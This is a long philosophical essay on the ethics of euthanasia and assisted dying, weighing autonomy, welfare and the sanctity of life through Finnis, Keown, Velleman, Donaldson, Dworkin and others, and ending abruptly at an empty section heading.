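Gorsuch's rule applies only to killing by private persons. He puts war and capital punishment in a separate category and notes that defenders of the sanctity of life disagree about them. If a state's authority can make intentional killing permissible, he needs to explain why a patient's consent never can.

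### Intending a death and foreseeing it

Finnis, Keown and Gorsuch all need a clear distinction between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. One test is whether the doctor's plan would have failed if the patient had lived. A doctor who performs euthanasia has failed if the patient survives, whereas one who gives a dying man strong pain relief, knowing that it may shorten his life, is pleased if he wakes up comfortable. Gorsuch notes that the American Medical Association accepted pain relief that might hasten death but rejected any treatment whose purpose was to cause it.

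Aiming at a death does differ from aiming at comfort, because only someone who aims at a death will try again if the patient survives. Gorsuch, whom Public Discourse quotes, also believes that intentional choices "reflect and shape our character" in a way that accidental results do not. But a doctor who helps a patient die out of compassion, after months of listening to her, may not reveal a bad character.

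Kamm uses the example of pain relief to argue against the rule. If a doctor may relieve a patient's pain even though this will hasten his death, death must be a lesser evil for him than the pain. Doctors may deliberately cause a patient a lesser evil for his own greater good, as when a surgeon amputates a leg. So if the patient consents, it's unclear why they may not also deliberately cause his death when death is the lesser evil. Finnis can reject the first step, because he denies that anyone can compare the two evils. But the traditional doctrine of double effect, which permits some foreseen deaths, requires that the bad effect not outweigh the good one. If he rejects such comparisons, Finnis needs another way to tell when a doctor may accept a death as a side effect. He could appeal to what is fair to the patient.

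Robert Young, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that double effect is irrelevant if death would not harm the patient, since there is no bad effect to excuse. Finnis would answer that the loss of a life is always bad, even when it ends suffering. Young also doubts some doctors' accounts of their own intentions. When a doctor withdraws life support from a patient who can't recover, sometimes the most natural explanation is that she intends the patient to die.

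Jeff McMahan's *The Morality of Assisting Others to Die* describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He doesn't intend to die, since he would be delighted if the grenade failed to explode. If he threw another soldier on it instead, he wouldn't intend that man's death either, but it would be murder if the man died. The moral difference is that the first soldier gives up his own life, while the second has not agreed to lose his.

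Gorsuch's own examples raise the same difficulty. In his view, whether the person who dies has consented hardly seems to matter. He defends a man who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the flood will kill people in a farmhouse who never agreed to it, because the man doesn't want them to die. Yet he would forbid anyone to help a patient die, even if she begs for it. He cannot justify the difference by pointing out that saving a town is a far greater good than ending one person's pain, because he wouldn't allow an intentional killing to save a town either.

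The distinction also affects patients who refuse treatment. Gorsuch would honour refusals from people who are tired of invasive tubes, want to go home or want to spare their families expense. But he thinks the right to refuse should not cover a patient who intends to die. Finnis agrees about the ethics, arguing in *A Philosophical Case Against Euthanasia* that ending a life by deliberate omission is morally no different from ending it by intervention.

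Suppose the woman with ALS says openly that she wants her doctors to stop the ventilator so that she will die. On this view her choice is wrong. Finnis lets doctors honour a refusal when they don't know that its purpose is suicidal, but she has told them. Keown says the right to refuse is "a shield, not a sword", and that his view need not lead to forced treatment. The doctors could then stop because they have no right to treat her body without her consent, whatever she hopes will follow. That position is sensible, but it gives real weight to her control over her body, even when she uses that control to end her life.

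### Velleman on the worth of a person

In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman tries to work out why he felt insulted when, at the start of a year of chemotherapy, he heard another philosopher defend a right to smoke and die early. He wants a secular counterpart to the sanctity of life that protects persons, not every living human body.

Velleman begins with the idea that what is good for a person is whatever it makes sense to want for her sake. People who hate themselves often stop caring whether their lives go well. This is consistent, because if a person didn't matter, her happiness wouldn't matter either. A person's good therefore matters only because she matters. Following Kant, he calls a person's importance her dignity. It is a value in her rather than for her, so she can't decline it as she might decline an honour.

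Velleman concludes that nobody can weigh dignity against benefits. *Suicide and the End of Persons* (2006) reports a comparison from one of his talks: a person who gives up happiness for money gives up what made money worth having. In his view, someone who ends her life for relief makes a similar mistake, because relief matters only for the sake of the person who gets it.

This is why Velleman would not let a patient's own judgment settle the matter, although he would usually defer to her about what is good for her. She has dignity as one person among others, so her opinion about its importance carries no special authority. He compares ending one's life in exchange for benefits to selling oneself into slavery, which he thinks is wrong at any price. The comparison is imperfect, since a slave, unlike a dead person, goes on living under someone else's control.

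Velleman allows an exception because respect for dignity doesn't always require keeping something in existence, as when an honour guard destroys a tattered flag. If pain takes over a patient's life so completely that she can pursue only relief, he argues, it has already destroyed the rational agency on which her dignity depends, and her death may be justified. But Velleman describes such a patient as being in "the twilight of his autonomy", so the people with the best case for help may be the least able to make a competent request. He did not know how to write a law that would allow only these deaths, and he was wary of legalization partly because, as he argues elsewhere, control over one's death can itself be a burden.

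### Replies to Velleman

McMahan (2017), in *Human Dignity, Suicide, and Assisting Others to Die*, takes Velleman to give dignity lexical priority over well-being, and argues that this has absurd implications. A soldier would not be permitted to sacrifice himself to save many comrades from losing their limbs, because that would destroy a person only to protect well-being. Doctors would have to save one life rather than prevent hundreds of people from becoming quadriplegic. Nobody would be permitted to drive to a shop for ice cream, since the trip slightly raises the risk of death and offers only pleasure.

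The doctors example doesn't seem to count against Velleman's view, because he objects to a particular kind of reason for ending a life and denies that people must preserve as many persons as possible. The ice cream example is harder for him to answer. He calls smoking a vice when the smoker thinks that enough pleasure could make up for an early death, and the driver in the ice cream example accepts a much smaller risk for the same kind of reason. If the size of the risk makes the difference, Velleman is weighing dignity against pleasure after all.

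McMahan also denies that a woman who ends her life to escape suffering treats herself as a mere means. Using people as instruments is wicked when it takes advantage of their presence, as when the soldier throws his comrade on the grenade. The woman takes advantage of nobody. She acts for her own sake because she thinks she matters, and a person who helps her at her request acts for her sake for the same reason. *Suicide and the End of Persons* expresses similar doubt that anyone can separate a person from her interests as Velleman does. Someone might care deeply about a friend's worth and, for that very reason, want her suffering to end.

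Velleman may be right that relief matters only because the person does, but the best reply seems to be that this doesn't rule out relief as a good enough reason for her life to end. Money is worth nothing without the things it can buy, whereas a dying woman's relief may be the only good anyone can still secure for her.

McMahan also attacks Velleman's starting point. He imagines an animal whose mind is so simple that the animal itself doesn't matter, although its pleasure and pain do. If this is possible, what is good for a thing can matter even when the thing itself does not. *Objections to Velleman on Suicide*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that Velleman could modify his argument without abandoning it, because persons may still have a worth of their own.

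Young objects that Velleman's view seems to conflict with the right to refuse life-prolonging treatment. A competent patient may refuse treatment because her life no longer has any value for her, which is the reason Velleman rejects. Velleman can answer that an act may be wrong even if no one else is entitled to prevent it. He says that he might not forcibly stop a suicide, and the same could apply to a refusal of treatment.

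But Velleman also believes it is wrong to help people do wrong. If the woman with ALS wants to die because her life has become a burden, the doctor who stops her ventilator appears to be helping her do wrong. Velleman could say, much as Keown does, that the doctor is merely ceasing to impose a treatment. He must then either accept that her control over her body can require others to do something that will end her life, even when he considers her reasons wrong, or tell the doctor to leave the ventilator on.

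### What a single answer leaves out

A competent woman with about a month to live might ask for help to die when drugs relieve only part of her pain. Keown would refuse however bad the pain became, though he would want her to have better care. Velleman would object unless the pain had destroyed her ability to live as a rational person. A hedonist would compare the suffering she faces with the effects on everyone else, and would treat her request mainly as evidence. Someone who thinks only respect for choices matters would help her, just as readily as if she had no pain and fifty good years ahead.

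These views give simpler answers than weighing several values does, and a rule that nobody can argue away is attractive in decisions about killing. But each view reaches its answer by giving no independent weight to something most people think matters, whether the patient's request, her pain or the life she would lose.

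## Does a person's choice give others a reason to help?

The woman with a month to live needs someone to agree to help her. A doctor who agrees might say that her choice is reason enough to help. Or he might say that her pain is a good reason for her to die sooner, and that her choice only means he doesn't wrong her by helping. If a patient's reasons for wanting to die are bad, her choice still counts in favour of helping on the first answer, but the second leaves the doctor with no reason to help.

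### Donaldson's dilemma

Donaldson takes his argument from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Euthyphro suggests that pious acts are the ones the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the gods' love makes an act pious, even a cruel act would be pious if they loved it. If the gods love an act because it is pious, something other than their love must make it pious.

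Donaldson adapts Plato's Euthyphro dilemma, with the patient in the place of the gods. Suppose a doctor says that helping a woman to die is right because she autonomously asked for it. If her reason for asking doesn't matter, her request alone makes helping right, even if her reason is trivial or spiteful. Donaldson calls this arbitrary. If her reason does matter, other people can judge whether it is good enough. But then her reason, rather than her request, makes helping right.

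Callahan had made a similar argument in 1992. He said that supporters of euthanasia appeal to self-determination but offer euthanasia only to people who are suffering. If self-determination alone justifies euthanasia, they have no grounds for this limit, and a doctor should be willing to kill a competent person who asks, whatever the reason. If suffering alone justifies it, they have no good grounds for denying euthanasia to suffering people who cannot ask. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on only one of the two values, but it has much less force against the joint view, which treats both as necessary.

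Safranek (1998), in *Autonomy and Assisted Suicide*, pointed out that people can do terrible things autonomously, and that a freely chosen crime is worse than a coerced one. So choosing an act doesn't make it acceptable. Defenders of autonomy usually answer that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Safranek replied that nobody can say what counts as harm without some view of what is good, and he thought this view, rather than autonomy, explains why people permit one free act and forbid another. He was right that they need such a view, but consent can still affect whether an act is wrong. For example, tattooing a customer is assault unless the customer consents.

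Donaldson also thinks the autonomy-only view fails to respect patients as moral agents. Moral agents act for reasons, and others respect them partly by taking those reasons seriously enough to accept or reject them. He says a doctor who grants a request regardless of the reasons treats the patient as a consumer. But a doctor can discuss a patient's reasons at length, tell her he finds them weak, and still think the decision is hers.

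### Removing an objection

Donaldson's dilemma assumes that if it is all right to help a patient die, something must make it right. Most permissible acts don't need anything to make them right. A barber may shave off a customer's hair even if the look won't suit him and he has no good reason to want it. Shaving it against the customer's will would be assault, but his consent removes that objection. If there is no other objection, the barber does nothing wrong.

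Davis and Mathison can explain in the same way why a willing doctor may help a patient die. Killing a person normally wrongs her because she hasn't agreed to lose her life, and that objection disappears if she freely asks to die. Her request doesn't have to make her death a good thing, just as the customer's request doesn't have to make the haircut a good one. Davis and Mathison also think the doctor has a strong reason to help, but not that he must, whereas Donaldson often aims at the stronger idea that a request creates "an imperative on others".

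But death is a far greater loss than a head of hair, and more objections may remain after the patient consents. Finnis thinks nobody may attack the good of life, and a defender of the joint view thinks a doctor may not do a patient great harm even with her consent. Donaldson mentions people who ask others to torture or enslave them, and few people think consent makes such treatment permissible. The permission to help someone die therefore depends on two claims, that the patient's request removes her own complaint and that nothing else makes the act wrong. Autonomy supports the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument about life, welfare and other people.

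A patient's request can also have authority for a good reason that differs from her reason for making it. If a woman lets her neighbour take apples from her tree, he doesn't steal them, whatever her motive. Her permission has this effect because people live better when they control some things of their own. This justifies her authority over the apples, but not every use she makes of it. A vote likewise counts even if the voter chose the candidate for a poor reason. Feinberg holds that people have this kind of authority over their own lives, which he calls personal sovereignty. If he is right, there is a good reason to let a patient decide whether to die, even when her choice is not well justified.

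Callahan doubted that people can hand over their lives for someone else to destroy, as they can with their property. He may have been right, but his doubt is about how far a person's authority extends, which the dilemma doesn't resolve.

The second half of the dilemma also causes trouble for people who accept it. If a woman's suffering alone justifies her death, it is unclear why it would be wrong to end the life of someone who suffers just as much and hasn't asked to die. Donaldson answers that autonomy protects people from force, deceit and coercion, which he thinks can never make a person's agency effective. This explains why nobody may act against a patient's wishes, but it is less helpful when a patient has expressed no wish either way. It seems simpler to say that the justification has two parts, since an act can be right both because a woman asked for it and because it will spare her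 pain.

### Whether a bad choice has any value

If it is good in itself for people to direct their own lives, then a patient's choice to die counts in favour of helping her, as well as removing an objection to doing so. The philosopher Joseph Raz limited this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, explains that Raz distinguished the capacity to choose from success in using it, and thought the value lies in choosing valuable options.

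*The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009) notes that Raz nevertheless regarded autonomy as good in itself. This is compatible with his limit on its value, just as courage may be good in itself when a firefighter shows it and yet add nothing good to a burglary. Raz thought the limit helped to explain why some freedoms matter more than others. If freedom were valuable however people used it, it would be hard to say why the freedom to worship matters more than the freedom to be cruel to animals.

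On this view, a patient's choice to die has value only if dying was worth choosing. If a recently paralysed man would have come to love his life again, his choice would not count at all in favour of his dying. This seems to support Donaldson. Yet Raz (2013), in *Death in Our Life*, defended a right to voluntary euthanasia that is not confined to people in extreme conditions. He based it on the value of the power to choose when and how one dies. A power can be worth having even though people sometimes misuse it. The freedom to marry is valuable although some marriages are disastrous, and it would lose much of its value if every couple had to prove they would be happy.

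Some philosophers think Raz's limit is too strict. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) rejects both his claim that autonomy matters only in pursuit of the good and his claim that bad options make no difference to its value. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choices. Suppose a woman with ALS could ask for help to die and decides every month to go on living. Living on is then her own decision in a way it would not be if she had no alternative, even if asking to die would be a mistake. This is a reason to keep the option open, but it doesn't show that anything good happens when someone takes it and doing so is a mistake.

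*Assisted dying and autonomy as an end in itself* (2026) goes further, in reply to an earlier paper by Donaldson. It contrasts a "catalytic" view of autonomy, which considers only the goals people pursue with it, with an "intrinsic" view, which holds that autonomy is valuable in itself. Someone who holds the intrinsic view can help a patient die because they respect her autonomy, even if they don't think her death is worthwhile.

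The value of choosing more clearly gives others a reason to leave a person alone than a reason to help. If a man decides to walk across the country backwards, his neighbours have a good reason not to stop him, because it's his life. It is less clear that they have a reason to walk beside him and warn him about the traffic. If they do, it probably comes from friendship or concern for his safety.

### Refusing blood and asking to die

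When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, her doctor must accept her refusal even if he thinks that her beliefs are false and that her death would be a waste. Some philosophers doubt that such refusals are autonomous, because they consider the beliefs irrational or the religious community too coercive. Coercion is less of a worry for the blood components that the religion now leaves to each member's conscience. Davis and Mathison accept that some Witnesses don't choose autonomously, but they see no reason to think this is true of all. They ask readers to imagine a Witness who is competent, well informed and free of pressure.

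Davis and Mathison compare the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood with a man who asks for help to die because he firmly believes that living on would be inconsistent with his values. They ask why his well-being should outweigh his autonomy if her autonomy outweighs her well-being. Allowing doctors to give the Witness blood by force would avoid the problem, but almost nobody will accept that. Davis and Mathison conclude that people must either let the man's choice outweigh his well-being too or find a difference between the two cases that explains why it should not.

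Many people would point out that a doctor who helps the man kills him, while a doctor who respects the Witness's refusal only lets her die. Davis and Mathison accept that killing is usually worse, but they think consent changes this. Punching someone is normally worse than failing to prevent a punch, but the usual reason for thinking so disappears if the person asked to be punched. They argue that killing, too, usually wrongs the victim because he hasn't consented, so the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why the man's consent should count for less than the Witness's refusal.

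A more promising difference is that the Witness has a right against interference, while the man needs someone's assistance. Davis and Mathison agree that duties to help are weaker, because helping takes time, skill and resources. They also think that forcing blood on the Witness would be a greater wrong than turning the man away. But if a doctor is willing to help him, the burden on the doctor is no longer a good reason to refuse. Anyone who still thinks the doctor would act wrongly needs another objection. If they object that the man's welfare outweighs his choice, they have to explain why the Witness's welfare doesn't outweigh her choice.

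This argument works against people who claim that autonomy always outranks a patient's own good but make an exception for assisted dying. But it depends on a disputable explanation of the Witness's right. Since Davis and Mathison accept that even an uninformed refusal can be valid, something besides autonomy must protect such refusals, most likely a right over one's own body. That right would also protect the Witness, and if it is enough to explain her case, the case doesn't show that autonomy always outranks well-being. The man who wants help to die can't rely on the same right, because nobody is proposing to touch him against his will.

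Davis and Mathison could say that people have rights over their bodies because autonomy matters. That is plausible, but a right can serve a value in one way without giving anyone a reason to serve it in every way. For example, a man's right to keep strangers out of his house protects his privacy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to help him hide from his creditors.

Donaldson argues that doctors must respect refusals because forcing treatment on a competent adult does psychological damage so severe that it outweighs even the good of saving her life. This prediction would be false of a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood, received it while unconscious and never found out. Most people would still say that the doctors wronged her. Donaldson could reply that secretly overriding her choice also prevents her from acting effectively as an agent. But if that is wrong even when it saves her life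 and does her no other harm, then her choice seems to matter for more than what it helps her achieve, and Donaldson denies that it does.

### The doctor as a second agent

Callahan thought that euthanasia could never be a matter of self-determination alone, because it takes two people. Even if a patient has a right to decide about her own life, he asked, how does that give a doctor a right to kill her? Donaldson says that someone who asks for help is asking another person to share her goal and act on it. The person asking and the person helping therefore both need a moral justification.

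He is surely right that doctors are responsible for what they do and can't excuse themselves by saying that the patient told them to. Suppose a man wants to send his sister a cruel letter. He may have a right to send it, in that nobody is entitled to stop him, but a friend who helps him write it also does something cruel. A right to make bad choices protects a person from interference, but it doesn't excuse everyone who helps.

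This affects a principle of McMahan's that Davis and Mathison quote. He holds that if a person may permissibly do something, someone else may do it for him at his request, provided this doesn't unfairly favour one person over another. The letter isn't a counterexample, because writing it was wrong. To use the principle to defend assisted dying, one has to show that the patient would do nothing wrong by ending her own life, and her right to decide isn't enough to show that.

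Esther Braun, a German ethicist, tries to reduce the helper's role. In *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide*, she defends only assistance in which the person takes the final step, and she regards it as the person's own autonomous action, not a medical procedure. It need not involve a doctor. According to *Critical Medical Ethics as an Approach to the Debate About Assisted Suicide*, right-to-die organizations are behind most assisted suicides in Germany. But Brock doubts that it matters much who acts last. If a doctor knowingly helped a patient kill a third person, everyone would hold both responsible, and he thinks they also act jointly when it is the patient who dies.

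Donaldson argued against Braun that nobody can help another person reach a goal without endorsing it. If so, someone who helps a disabled woman to die endorses the judgment that her death would be good, even if the law doesn't mention disability. Braun answered in *Reasons for providing assisted suicide and the expressivist objection* (2024) that respect for an autonomous choice can itself be a reason to help. She added that she was worried about what laws express rather than what an individual helper thinks.

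Helping someone doesn't seem to require endorsing their choice. Librarians fetch books they consider worthless, and lawyers draft wills they consider unfair, because the decision belongs to someone else. But they rarely think the person they are helping is about to suffer a great loss. The more a patient would lose by getting what she wants, the harder it is to see respect for her choice as a sufficient reason to help.

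Donaldson's comparison of assisted dying to marriage, made against Holzman, is about who has the power to decide. Some critics of assisted dying laws go further and say that a patient who depends on her doctors' approval isn't exercising autonomy at all. The philosopher Merrell replies in *How Not to Think About the Autonomy-Based Argument for Physician-Assisted Suicide* (Psychiatric Times) that a car owner who needs a mechanic's cooperation can still decide for himself to have the car repaired. Requiring two people to agree leaves each of them free to make an autonomous decision. But the doctor's freedom to decide doesn't determine which reasons for agreeing are good, just as a woman's freedom to turn down a proposal doesn't determine whom she should marry.

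Marckmann and Hirsch use a patient's welfare to guide individual doctors, but not to decide who qualifies for help. They describe a woman with an incurable cancer behind the nose who has several months to live. Palliative care controls her pain, but it can't prevent further paralysis or treat the ulcers that the tumour causes. A doctor who is willing in principle but uncertain about her case may find it reassuring that she has no clearly better alternative, though Marckmann and Hirsch say helping her would be legitimate even if she had one.

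This is a practical way to run a hospital, but if a much better alternative gives one doctor a good moral reason to decline, it's hard to see why it doesn't give every doctor the same reason. Marckmann and Hirsch can say that doctors may weigh this reason differently, and that it never makes helping wrong. They would then agree with Davis and Mathison about what is permissible, while giving welfare a larger role in what a thoughtful doctor does.

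### How asking can create a reason

People sometimes acquire a reason to do something simply because someone asks them. The philosopher David Enoch begins *Giving Practical Reasons* with the example of a mediocre draft paper on a subject the reader doesn't care about. The reader has no reason to look at it until Enoch asks him to. Enoch calls this "robust" reason-giving and distinguishes it from two other ways of giving reasons. A passenger who tells a driver that the light is red only points out a reason the driver already had. A shopkeeper who raises the price of milk gives customers a reason to buy less, but only by changing the facts their existing reasons apply to.

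A request to die can give a doctor a reason to help in more than one of these ways. The doctor usually learns from it something about how bad the patient's life has become, and so becomes aware of a reason he already had to relieve her suffering. That fits the second half of Donaldson's dilemma, in which the patient's grounds for her request provide the reason to help. But if her request also gives the doctor a robust reason, the first half is less absurd than Donaldson suggests. Enoch's request gives a reason even though his paper is mediocre, and that does not seem arbitrary.

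*How Requests Create Reasons* suggests that people already have a loose duty to help others, which doesn't specify whom to help or how, and that a request creates a reason to help by making this duty specific. On this account, the reason depends on both the request and the earlier duty, so neither half of the dilemma describes it correctly.

The account also suggests a limit, because if the earlier duty is a duty to help, a request can only select among acts that would count as helping. Suppose a friend asks for help burning the only copy of his novel, and he will obviously be heartbroken next week. It isn't clear that joining in would help him in the relevant sense. Similarly, if death would be a terrible loss for a patient, her request may give the doctor no reason of this kind. Defenders of autonomy can answer that helping people often means serving their aims even when those differ from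 what is good for them. Someone who drives a generous man to the bank so that he can give away his savings is certainly helping him. How far a request can give others a reason to help therefore depends partly on whether people owe each other help with their aims or with their welfare.

Requests also leave the other person some freedom to decline. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* holds that any good theory has to explain both this freedom and the fact that requests can give people new reasons. A colleague who declines to read Enoch's draft because he is busy may have done nothing wrong, but if he had promised to read it, he would need a much better excuse.

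### What a doctor may do and what he must do

People who argue about assisted dying often fail to distinguish the claims that a doctor may help, that he has a reason to help and that he must help. Autonomy most strongly supports the first. A free and informed request removes the patient's own complaint, which is a large part of why killing is normally wrong. But the doctor may help only if neither the value of life, nor the patient's welfare, nor the claims of other people is enough to make helping wrong. Someone who thinks all three matter can still conclude that he may help, but they can't reach that conclusion from autonomy alone.

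It is less certain that autonomy alone gives a doctor a reason to help. Davis and Mathison think there is a strong pro tanto reason to comply with an autonomous request. Ordinary requests seem to give a weaker reason, which the doctor can set aside fairly easily and which may disappear if complying would be terrible for the patient. But when she is suffering badly, he has a reason to relieve her suffering whether or not she asks him to help her die. By asking, she tells him which kind of relief she wants and permits him to consider one that he could not otherwise offer.

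Autonomy alone doesn't show that a doctor must help. Brock thought that doctors' own values deserve respect and that a doctor who objects should transfer the patient to someone else. Similarly, *An Ethical Reflection on Assisted Dying, Inequity Within Palliative Medicine Services* explains that in medical care as a whole, United Kingdom law lets patients refuse the treatment doctors offer but generally gives them no right to demand treatment.

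A duty to help would have to come from something other than the person's choice. Donaldson points out that if acts are good because they satisfy people's preferences, it might be wrong for a doctor to refuse. But that duty would rest on a theory of what is good for people, and a strong enough opposing preference could cancel it. Schüklenk argues that doctors ought to provide assisted dying where only they are allowed to. This argument also relies on more than the patient's choice, because it appeals to the monopoly that the law gives doctors. If every doctor within reach refuses to help a woman who qualifies, she may have a serious complaint, but it seems to be mainly against the state that forbids anyone else to help her.

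## Patients who cannot choose

A patient who asks to die gives her doctor permission to help and tells him something about how bad her life has become. Infants, unconscious people and people with advanced dementia can do neither. Others still have to decide how to treat them, and sometimes whether to keep them alive.

### When there is no choice to respect

An infant's pain counts against monism about autonomy, because it matters even though she has never chosen anything. A monist could reply that relieving it protects her future autonomy, but that reply doesn't cover a newborn whose painful condition will kill her within weeks. Her parents can choose for her, but they have to choose for her sake. If they told the doctors to leave her in pain, the doctors should refuse.

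A monist about autonomy has more to say about adults who have lost capacity, because they once had values of their own. An advance directive records what such a person decided. When there is no directive, relatives or doctors can use substituted judgment, working out what the person would have decided. Brandt (2014), in *The Logical Slippery Slope Is Neither Slippery nor Logical*, explains that in Canada whoever decides for a patient must follow the wishes and values the patient had while competent. The patient's best interests become the standard only if nobody can find out what those wishes and values were.

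Substituted judgment stretches the idea of autonomy further than a directive does, because a patient who signs a directive has made a decision. If a patient left no directive and her son says she would have hated living like this, he may well be right, and acting on what he says may be a good way of respecting her, but she still hasn't decided anything. Neither method works for someone who has never been competent.

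The autonomy-only view doesn't cover patients who can't choose. For these patients, Davis and Mathison let well-being guide the doctor instead, so they too need to say whether death could ever serve a patient's well-being.

### Margo's earlier wishes

The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, describe her as eating heartily and happily looking at the same magazines for hours. They ask whether her doctors should withhold antibiotics if she caught a pneumonia that the drugs could easily cure.

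Dworkin thought that Margo's directive kept its authority. He called this precedent autonomy, which *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains as a person's past ability to govern her future self. He argued that autonomy protects the ability to shape a life according to one's own character and values. It cannot matter only because people know best what is good for them, since people also respect choices that they think are bad for the person choosing. If that were the only reason, the younger Margo would have had little authority over a kind of life she had never experienced. Margo can still want things from one moment to the next, but she can no longer shape her life according to her values. On Dworkin's view, her directive therefore stands as the last decision she made while she could.

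Dworkin also denied that treating her would clearly be good for her. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success in her own eyes. A woman who has always prized her independence may think ten contented years of dementia would spoil the life she had made. Dworkin believed this critical interest survives even after she has forgotten it. He accepted that other people might have good reasons to treat Margo anyway, but he thought doing so would violate her autonomy.

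The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she bases such limits on the shortcomings of deciding in advance and on society's duty to protect the interests of people with disabilities. Someone like Margo, for example, may imagine dementia as unbroken misery while she is healthy. A doctor could correct a patient who held this belief while refusing treatment today, and she could change her mind, but Margo can no longer have that conversation.

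*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* attributes to Dresser the more radical objection that Margo is now a "new person". If so, her directive is one person's instruction to let another die. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin discusses theories that a person ceases to exist once she has lost all important connections of memory and personality with her former self. He rejects them, and the way people treat Margo seems to support him. Her children visit her because she is their mother, and nobody thinks her house has changed owners.

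Dresser doesn't need the more radical claim that Margo has become a different person, because the same person's interests can change. Dworkin can reply that Margo has not reconsidered her decision but has lost the ability to reconsider it. When a Jehovah's Witness who has firmly refused blood asks for it in a delirium, many people would think her earlier refusal still counts. But the Witness may recover and be horrified that doctors gave her blood. Margo will never regret being treated, and if she dies of pneumonia she will lose years she would have enjoyed.

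Both sides seem to have identified something that matters. A pluralist can treat the directive as a strong pro tanto reason to withhold treatment and Margo's present happiness as a strong reason to give it. The answer might then depend on details such as how much she knew about dementia when she signed, and whether treatment would mean a week of tablets or months of frightening procedures. Anyone who gives precedent autonomy lexical priority has to withhold even the tablets, whereas a hedonist has to give them however carefully Margo had thought about her decision, unless the effects on other people outweigh the benefit to her.

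If Margo's directive had asked for euthanasia, the case for following it would be weaker. Her refusal of antibiotics relies on a right to refuse unwanted treatment, while euthanasia would require someone to end the life of a cheerful woman who no longer understands why. A defender of the joint view could count her directive as an autonomous request, but would also need to show that death would benefit her. It would benefit her only if her critical interests count for more than the life she is enjoying.

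### Two disputes in Ontario

Earlier wishes can also be for more treatment than doctors think will help. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* (Landry, Patel and colleagues, 2019) describes two men, DW and JEP, who were in intensive care in Ontario with advanced dementia and failing organs. Their doctors believed that further aggressive treatment would only cause discomfort and prolong dying, and asked the families to agree to comfort care without resuscitation. The families refused, and the disputes went to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal, which sided with DW's family in 2011 and JEP's in 2017.

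Neither man had left written instructions about treatment. JEP had refused to discuss this with his family doctor, but his relatives testified that he would "want everything done". The relative deciding for DW said that DW regarded stopping life support as equivalent to suicide. DW's daughter said that he had told a friend with multiple sclerosis to keep fighting and praying. She knew that he was suffering, but said that he would have preferred to suffer, and that he thought forgoing treatment was a sin for which he would go to hell.

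Ontario's consent law says a substitute must follow any applicable wish that the patient expressed while capable and at least sixteen years old. The wish may be spoken, and the patient need not have repeated it or understood its consequences. The substitute turns to the patient's best interests only if there is no such wish or it is impossible to follow. Landry and colleagues point out that "impossible" means physically impossible, so it doesn't matter whether the treatment would do any good. A policy of the province's medical regulator also required doctors to attempt resuscitation during a dispute, unless resuscitation could not achieve its physiological goal.

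Landry and colleagues think these rules made autonomy count for too much. They follow the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer, who recognize three good reasons to withhold life-prolonging treatment: the patient validly refuses it, it would do too little good to justify the public money, or it is against the patient's interests. They argue that the Ontario law left little room for the last two. They would have substitutes consider benefit and fairness even when the patient's wishes are known. They would also let doctors decline to offer treatment that has no reasonable chance of benefit, but would have them err on the side of treatment when there is reasonable doubt.

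Their argument about fairness is the stronger one. A wish to receive treatment is a request, and nobody's autonomy gives them an unlimited claim to an intensive care bed that another patient needs. The argument about benefit is more difficult. If DW sincerely believed that accepting death would damn him, even someone who thinks his belief was false would find it hard to say that comfort care was plainly in his interests. Landry and colleagues also cite a study in which only 20 percent of doctors' survival estimates for terminally ill patients came within a third of the actual time, which is a reason to be careful about giving doctors more power to decide that treatment is useless.

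The criticism also doesn't fit the two cases equally well. The board found that DW had never expressed a wish that applied to the proposed treatment. Without such a wish, the law already required his substitute to consider his best interests, which include the values and beliefs he held while capable. The dispute was therefore more about whether a patient's religious convictions are part of his interests than about whether wishes should override interests.

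### Keown's argument from benefit

DW's relatives were sure that he would rather suffer than die. Many patients who can't speak for themselves have left no such evidence. If one of them is suffering terribly and nothing relieves it, a defender of the joint view has to say whether ending her life would be permissible.

Keown (2022), in *The Logical Link Between Voluntary and Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, argues that if benefit helps to justify a death on request, as the joint view holds, it is enough to justify the same death for a patient who suffers just as much but can't ask for it. He reasons that a doctor who agrees to help on that view must have judged that the patient would be better off dead, and can make the same judgment about a patient who can't ask. Keown adds that doctors also have a duty to benefit patients who lack capacity. For example, no surgeon refuses to remove a diseased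 kidney just because the patient can't consent.

Keown imagines identical twin brothers who have the same terminal illness and are in the same unbearable pain. One is competent and asks for euthanasia for himself and for his brother, who can't ask. The doctor decides whether to grant the request. As Keown writes in *Voluntary Euthanasia & Physician-assisted Suicide*, "The patient proposes but the doctor disposes." Keown asks why a doctor who agrees that death would benefit the first twin should withhold that benefit from the second.

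Keown's conclusion is narrower than critics sometimes suppose, because he assumes that the patient has not refused euthanasia in advance and that nobody has good reason to think she would refuse it. He doesn't claim that the joint view permits killing competent people who want to live. He also leaves open whether voluntary euthanasia is right, so a supporter of voluntary euthanasia could use his argument to call for wider permission.

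It also does not extend to permanently unconscious patients, since they have no suffering to end. *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* states that one practice leads logically to another only if the reasons for the first also apply to the second. The philosopher Margaret Battin defended ending the lives of some permanently comatose patients, but she appealed to the fair use of medical resources. Her argument is more alarming because it relies on other people's needs rather than the patient's good.

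### Two conditions and a painting

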